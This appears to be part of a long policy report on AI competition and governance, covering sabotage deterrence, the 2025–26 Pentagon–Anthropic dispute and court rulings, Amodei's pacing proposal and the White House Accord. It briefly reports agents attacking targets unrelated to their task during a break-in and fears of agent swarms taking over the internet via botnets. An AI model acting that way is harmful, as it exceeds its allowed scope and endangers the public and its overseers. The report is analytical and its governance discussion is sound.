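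Detection may become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that progress in algorithms and chips doesn't depend on one large site, and that developers may eventually manage without huge data centres. Sabotage would then delay superintelligence, not prevent it. Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training runs often go wrong anyway, because this gives saboteurs cover. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug doesn't learn that its rival is willing to strike. It may also retaliate for an attack that never happened if it blames its rival for a real bug.

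If developers secure their systems well enough to keep out hackers, a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project has only missiles left. It might then fire on a nuclear power's data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was being trained there. The threat of attack also works as a deterrent only if both sides believe that a breakthrough would be intolerable, because a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect an attack over it.

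Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence completely, because racing could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. They would consider it if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close. This limit is sensible because sabotage in an emergency could give states time to reach an agreement, but a permanent policy of sabotage would require them to judge a rival's secret software correctly year after year.

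### Race talk as an argument against rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) focuses more on how people use the idea of a race than on whether the race exists. It describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained in the race does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, which supporters said was needed to avoid the risk of losing to China. The ban did not become law.

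Abiri, a law professor, thinks the belief survives because it is useful to companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who like a simple story. He argues that it fails on its own terms. For it to hold, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, rules would have to slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed would have to make the country safer. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The gap is bigger by other measures, but even a lead of several months is short compared with the time it takes to rebuild a regulator.

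His claim that good rules often help innovation is less certain. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which companies had decades to adapt to. A rule that delays a new AI model by a month could matter more to a company whose lead lasts seven weeks.

One reply is that the rivalry is real, whoever benefits from talking about it, as the disputes over distillation and stolen secrets show. Abiri accepts that AI poses national security challenges. Talk of a race also doesn't always serve companies' commercial interests. Chipmakers earn money by selling to China, and industry lobbying helped to loosen the export controls, according to *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025). Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for democracies to gain military superiority through AI, has also called for strong regulation.

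But a real rivalry doesn't justify removing safety rules. Hendrycks and colleagues take the threat from China very seriously and still reject a hands-off policy, because it would let terrorists and hostile states obtain dangerous models. So Abiri's argument is convincing against people who mention China and give no further argument. Someone who objects to a particular rule should be able to say how much delay it causes and what China would do in that time.

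### Four kinds of state involvement

A government that takes AI seriously has options besides racing and leaving companies alone. It can regulate companies from a distance, offer them help in return for access, build something jointly with them, or take them over.

| | Who controls the model | Who pays | Main gain for safety | Main new danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation at arm's length | The company, within legal limits | The company, plus the cost of a regulator | The same minimum rules for every competitor | Officials who know too little, or rules that end at the border |
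| Bargain of help for access | The company | The company for its models and power supply, the state for security help and testing | Better protection against theft, and officials who understand the models | A state that depends on the companies it should check |
| Joint project | The state sets the goals and the companies' staff do the work | Mostly the state | Fewer competitors at home | An alarmed rival, and one target for spies and missiles |
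| Nationalisation | The state | The state | Power to stop work without losing customers | No independent check on whoever runs it |

Arm's-length regulation most directly addresses the reason companies gave for weakening their own safety rules, which was that careful developers lose ground to less careful competitors. If every developer in a market must meet the same standard, as under the EU's AI Act, a careful one no longer loses by meeting it. But a regulator in Brussels or Washington can't bind a developer that stays out of its market, does little to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, and has to judge technology that the companies understand much better.

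Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, designed their bargain to reduce that ignorance. (Buchanan discloses that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic.) The companies need things that only the government can provide or make possible, such as electricity and visas for foreign researchers. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Companies would pay for it, but the government would have to speed up permits and grid connections. Visas matter because 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. The government can also warn companies about foreign hackers and help them vet staff.

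In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use their models, and work more closely with CAISI on testing. Buchanan and Collins compare this to nineteenth-century American railways. Private companies planned and built most of the lines, while the government organised permits and set safety rules for brakes and couplings.

Unlike the railway rules, the testing in their bargain is voluntary, so a company could accept the electricity and still release a model that had done badly in a test. The government would find it awkward to object if its own agencies were waiting to use that model. A stronger bargain would make the help depend on passing the tests and leave the decision to an office that doesn't buy AI. Without those conditions, the bargain could speed up the race more than it improves safety, because electricity, talent and protection from theft all help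 companies build faster.

In a joint project, the government would pay companies to build one system together, much as it paid DuPont to make plutonium. This could remove the race among American companies, and fewer teams usually meant less danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But most of that benefit depends on the project being careful, and the Commission wanted one "dedicated to racing". China would also see a single American project as the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage. The project might have to exclude foreign researchers for security reasons, and so lose many of the best people.

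Including China in the project would remove much of that provocation. Some writers have proposed an international laboratory or monopoly, like the early plans for international control of atomic energy. Rendall and colleagues expect these proposals to face some of the obstacles that the atomic plans faced. They are more hopeful about joint research limited to safety, which could succeed even if the larger schemes fail.

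Nationalisation would give the most control to the government, which could stop training a dangerous model without worrying about customers or investors. Companies could no longer refuse to show it their models. But the government would have to pay the owners and take over the industry's costs. Leading AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, more than the entire federal R&D budget. Buying the companies would also not stop researchers from resigning, as some of Google's did over Maven.

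State ownership would also leave pressure to race, because competition between countries would replace competition for customers, and officials might accept greater risks. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the Manhattan Project's Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, with officials who might accept a risk above 10 per cent to avoid falling behind in AI. The state would also be inspecting its own work. An outside agency can publicly embarrass a company over a bad test result, but officials can classify their own.

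Concentrated power is a danger under all four arrangements, since a private company with a decisive advantage would be no more accountable than a general. The arrangements differ in how many people could refuse to cooperate. Under regulation, the courts, competitors and the government could act against a company that abused its model. A bargain keeps those checks but gives the government reasons not to use them. In a joint project or a nationalised industry, the same few officials could control the most capable model, the secrecy around it and the armed forces, and Congress might not learn enough to object. A country that chose either would need to settle in advance who could give the system orders and who could refuse them, because the people in control would have little reason to accept limits later.

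## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how its models may be used, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human control. In 2026, the government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

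### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of it. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review.

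Officials used a version called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the commercial one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

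In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop its limits and let the Pentagon and its contractors use the model for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, cutting them from 25 pages to two conditions, according to ChinaTechNews's *US AI arms race* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*.

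Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two conditions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals.

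Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

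### The break

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from hosting Claude for a private hospital.

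The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. It was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only work for the Pentagon. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns. The estimate came from a company that was suing, and Anthropic's reported valuation later passed $900 billion. But Lin had already blocked the broadest measures with a temporary order on 26 March, so the company's later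 growth is weak evidence of what effect those measures would have had.

### Rivals and their staff

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. OpenAI cited existing law and Pentagon policy as support for those limits, and soon added clearer wording on the surveillance of Americans. Axios had reported a few days earlier that xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. Under Hegseth's January order, Google and every other supplier would face the same demand in new contracts.

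In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he had just lost a customer to OpenAI, but the two approaches do differ. A limit that depends on current law changes when the law changes or when government lawyers reinterpret it, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed in force until Anthropic agreed to change them.

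Google's staff had protested against their own employer over Project Maven, but in this dispute employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting a competitor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists that brief, along with briefs for Anthropic from retired senior officers and 149 former judges. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

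### Two laws with different wording

Anthropic had to litigate in two courts because challenges under one of the laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
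|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the court require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
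| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2 to 1 |

Lin concluded that the older law was about hidden attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary. She also found that Michael's main fear had no basis. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model does not change by itself. Anthropic could change it only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon would test before use. The government stopped defending the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. Lin replied that many other suppliers could do the same.

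The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. An intelligence official should have assessed the risk, but Michael assessed it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but did not describe any he had considered. His lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

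Two of the three judges in Washington read the newer law differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, Anthropic was manipulating the product's design by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, even if its intentions were noble. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

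The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no less intrusive option. Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the government could instead decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a complete break to a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

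Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. Her best point is that the word "maliciously" adds very little if any deliberate change to a product counts as manipulation. The majority's best point is that Congress could have copied the older law's wording in 2018 but chose broader words.

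### When a safeguard counts as a risk

The negotiations had been about contract terms, but the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. Signing the Pentagon's contract would not have removed those restrictions. The government told the California court that it would have worried about secret changes to the model even if Anthropic had accepted its terms.

Restrictions trained into a model can cause problems for officials. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless counted past refusals against the company, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

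If training a model to refuse some requests counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate any frontier developer, because they all do it. The National Law Review says the same reasoning could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether it could also cover a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. The Pentagon doesn't have to designate such companies and would gain nothing by excluding them all, so the more likely danger is that officials will use the power only against companies they dislike.

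### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms for two years, and officials had praised its work during that time. Nobody had called the company a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The day before the designation, Michael had also written that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

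The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for AI safety for years and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin also ruled on Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on private business. A failed Pentagon negotiation doesn't explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which a customer might want after any serious contract dispute. But Michael's remark about the press is hard to reconcile with the view that only the contract mattered.

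The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon acted. Lin cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the government should have given the company Hesai notice and a chance to reply before the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, the majority thought a chance to reply afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. The war with Iran began within days of the break.

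The war had influenced the D.C. Circuit from the start. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Claude was being used in that war at the time, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

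On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court, as Foretek (2026) reported. No decision had been reported by early December.

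Courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still thinks one is likely, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but not how often it declines. The dissent and the conflict with the California ruling probably help Anthropic more than those cases do.

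### The commander's case and the developer's

A commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei also can't be voted out, unlike the politicians who decide how the country fights.

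As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but officers can't plan an operation around a phone call to a supplier that might say no. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington.

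This is a strong argument for buying a different model, and for keeping other suppliers from using Claude in systems where a refusal could lead to deaths. It does not justify banning Claude from civilian agencies. Hegseth also weakened the argument by saying that he had many other suppliers, since a company that is easy to replace cannot veto military operations.

Lin thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The two don't necessarily conflict, since a government can fear a supplier because it depends on the supplier's product. But a government in that position would normally try to secure its supply, and the Pentagon expelled Anthropic while still using its product.

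On the other side, a developer that has trained and tested its model may know about failures the buyer hasn't seen. If an aircraft maker knows that a wing may break above a certain speed, it should refuse to approve flights above that speed, whatever the air force wants. A company may also refuse work it thinks is wrong. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes it hard to believe he wanted to control its operations.

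Anthropic's objection that models are not reliable enough for weapons should weaken as models improve. Tests can show whether a model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon already does its own testing. The company's objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because officials with a better model can watch more people. The "all lawful uses" standard leaves limits on surveillance to the law, but agencies often interpret surveillance law in secret, as the NSA did for its bulk collection of phone records before Snowden's disclosures.

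The developer's case also has a weakness. If every company able to build a frontier model refused the same use, they would in effect ban it without a public vote. That was not the situation in February 2026, when OpenAI was ready to sign within hours.

### Customer, regulator and opponent

The government kept using and seeking Anthropic's models throughout the dispute, while other officials restricted them or fought the company in court.

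| 2026 | What the government did | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Designated Anthropic a supply chain risk | Opponent |
| April | Discussed working together on Mythos Preview at the White House, while the NSA and NASA reportedly began using it | Customer |
| 12 to 30 June | Restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions after CAISI had tested new safeguards | Regulator |
| Mid-July | Told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September | Customer and opponent |
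| Mid-August | Told the same contractors that they need not do so immediately | Customer |
| 25 September | Won in the D.C. Circuit | Opponent |
| 29 September | Signed the White House Accord with Anthropic and five other companies | Partner |

The July letter came from the Air Force, according to *US AI arms race*. Contractors had about six weeks to comply or risk losing Pentagon business. The Pentagon reversed the order about a month later, but warned that it could reinstate it depending on the court cases. Contractors that acted promptly had therefore spent money on a change they might not have needed.

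The September ruling made enforcement more likely again. The National Law Review told contractors to expect more demands to stop using Anthropic's products in government work. It was unclear whether those demands would cover an accounting or personnel system that ran on Claude and only indirectly supported a contract. Some contractors might drop Anthropic completely to be safe, so the designation could have some of the effect of the wider ban that Lin had struck down.

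Meanwhile the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, kept testing Mythos. It used the model to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One official who had recently left the government compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament". Competition with other countries gave Anthropic some protection, because the agencies that most feared falling behind did not want to lose its models.

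A company without such a model would have less protection and more reason to be careful about what it tells officials. The D.C. Circuit used Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude as evidence of a risk. Michael also held it against the company that an executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use. The Fable 5 suspension had already given developers a reason not to disclose weaknesses. These responses give them another, so they may also tell CAISI less.

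There is little evidence yet that this has happened. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with CAISI two months after the designation, and Anthropic later promised the government closer cooperation. These companies may have concluded that cooperating was safer than refusing. It is also hard to detect when a developer leaves a doubt out of a report.

As a precaution, another developer could agree on limits before the armed forces come to depend on its model, write down who decides in an emergency, and set out how the customer can move to another supplier. But Anthropic had limits in writing and offered to help with a transition, and neither prevented the designation. The government could do more by keeping safety testers separate from the officials who buy models, so that those officials don't use a reported weakness against the developer in a contract dispute.

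Congress could also settle the underlying question by passing laws on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Elected politicians would then set the limits on "all lawful uses," and no company could win a contract by accepting a use that its rival had refused.

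## Voluntary agreements and talks with China, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were still in court, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed a way for companies and governments to act on the idea. By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and six American companies had signed the White House Accord, though no court could enforce either agreement.

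### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He was not asking companies to stop training models.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

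Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research, far more than the summer's pauses had allowed, could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's first step was for every frontier developer to host evaluators from an outside body such as METR and give them the kind of access employees have. CAISI and AISI usually see a model when it is nearly finished. Embedded evaluators would also examine how the company trains its models, report incidents and check whether staff follow the company's own rules. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors are public officials with legal powers, whereas a company could ask its evaluators to leave.

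The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no specific promise (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse of a model, but it would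 do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Zuckerberg suggested that a joint slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. Trump declared the day after Amodei's essay that "whoever wins AI, wins." That is a serious objection if only American companies slow down. If they are seven months ahead of Chinese companies, as Epoch's average suggests, and work at half speed for a year while the Chinese companies carry on as before, they would lose six months of progress and finish one month ahead.

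Amodei also wanted to slow China, through tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. These measures make his second step less risky for the United States, but they may make the third harder, since China regards the chip controls as an attack on its economy.

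### Why companies can't simply agree on a pace

Amodei wrote that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The likely obstacle is US antitrust (competition) law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. If the leading developers agreed to release nothing new before June, customers could argue that they had limited output. The agreement would also spare each developer the risk of being overtaken.

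A safety motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society said low bids led to unsafe work, but the Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was dangerous. Enforcers also have reason to distrust companies that agree to hold back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. If the accusation was right, their agreement slowed the development of safety technology.

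It is uncertain how a court would treat a narrow pact, such as a promise not to release models that fail an agreed safety test. Executives who break antitrust law can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses, so even a company with a good case might not want to test it in court.

The law allows a company to slow down alone, or to let in evaluators because a rival has done so. This may be one reason Altman matched the first step and neither he nor Musk promised to slow by any particular amount, though commercial interest would explain their replies just as well.

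Companies and officials have several ways to reduce the legal risk:

- Companies can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge an agreement. A favourable reply doesn't bind customers, who can still sue.
- They can register joint research under a 1984 law, which limits damages to the actual loss and has judges weigh the benefits. This suits shared safety research better than a pact on release dates.
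- The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence if someone sues. Hegseth had threatened to use other powers in the same law against Anthropic.
- Congress can exempt safety agreements, or set the pace itself, so that companies have nothing to agree on.

Informal encouragement from the White House would not be enough to protect companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the argument of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices that they should be excused because federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it.

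In November, Amodei turned to legislation, proposing a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Such a law would solve the antitrust problem and bind the companies that had made no commitments, but Congress would have to pass it.

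Part of the reasoning behind the plan is Amodei's argument that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety, because job candidates and customers reward good practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field. He also admits that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens his case for staying in front.

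### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page agreement with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements.

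The companies promised four layers of checks, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set dates for the checks, according to CNA (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | What it can still decide | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to keep them from hacking in unintended ways | What result is bad enough to delay a model | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
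| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How much authority the team has | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess the same controls | Which auditor, and what methods it uses | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Which directors, and what they do about a bad report | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

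The signatories will also meet to develop common standards, and they acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The four layers don't require a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. A company must ensure problems are fixed, but it has not promised to stop training or selling a model in the meantime.

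Amodei described the Accord as advocating steps similar to his own. The Accord is closest to his first step, which calls for embedded evaluators who would be present all the time, but an auditor who visits for a few weeks could satisfy it. Its promise to develop common standards covers a small part of his second step. The companies did not agree to limit the pace of development.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, but neither signed. Their companies were among the seven that made the voluntary commitments of 2023. Of those seven, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the new commitments.

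The four layers closely resemble the way American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. The details of these checks matter. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting and other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep its client happy. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, created a public body to inspect auditors, and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts.

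The AI companies have accepted the structure of this system without those rules. An AI auditor also has a harder job than an accountant, who can compare a company's books with published accounting standards. The December timetable makes the auditor's job harder still, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards, and each company may write its own. If the companies allow it, auditors could use that month to improve the standards.

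### Fast promises and self-policing

Supporters of the Accord can point to its speed. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have a working set of checks about four months after signing. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. Amodei argued for voluntary standards alongside regulation because "passing laws can take time" and AI is moving quickly. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard within weeks when a new kind of failure appears.

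Zuckerberg, who had resisted a joint slowdown, called the Accord a significant step because every major American laboratory had committed to the same layers of review. These commitments have some value even without penalties, because once a company has publicly promised to have an outside auditor by a certain date, journalists, investors and its own staff can ask who the auditor is. A false statement to customers or investors about safety checks could also lead to a lawsuit under existing law.

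Critics object that the companies will be judging themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Past voluntary rules give the critics some support, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards when a rival is careless. The companies could rewrite the Accord's standards in the same way, and the public might not see either version.

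The critics' case is strongest when the danger is to people outside the company. If an audit finds that a popular model would help someone attack a power grid, the directors who receive the report are responsible to shareholders, who would lose money if the model were withdrawn. A requirement to send serious findings to CAISI would reduce this conflict of interest without giving officials a veto over releases.

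### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the task force's three vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members. David Sacks, who previously advised Trump on AI, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside.

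Some of these people have useful experience. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company accounts, and has cited it and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law, so he could tell companies which safety agreements it would tolerate. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and knows how the industry raises money.

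Michael's appointment is awkward after his dispute with Anthropic. A developer may hesitate to tell the Force about a weakness in its model if Michael might read the report.

The Force can study problems and make recommendations, but it has no reported power to test a model or stop a release. It has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. The report is meant to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force will also look at threats to infrastructure such as energy, transport and water.

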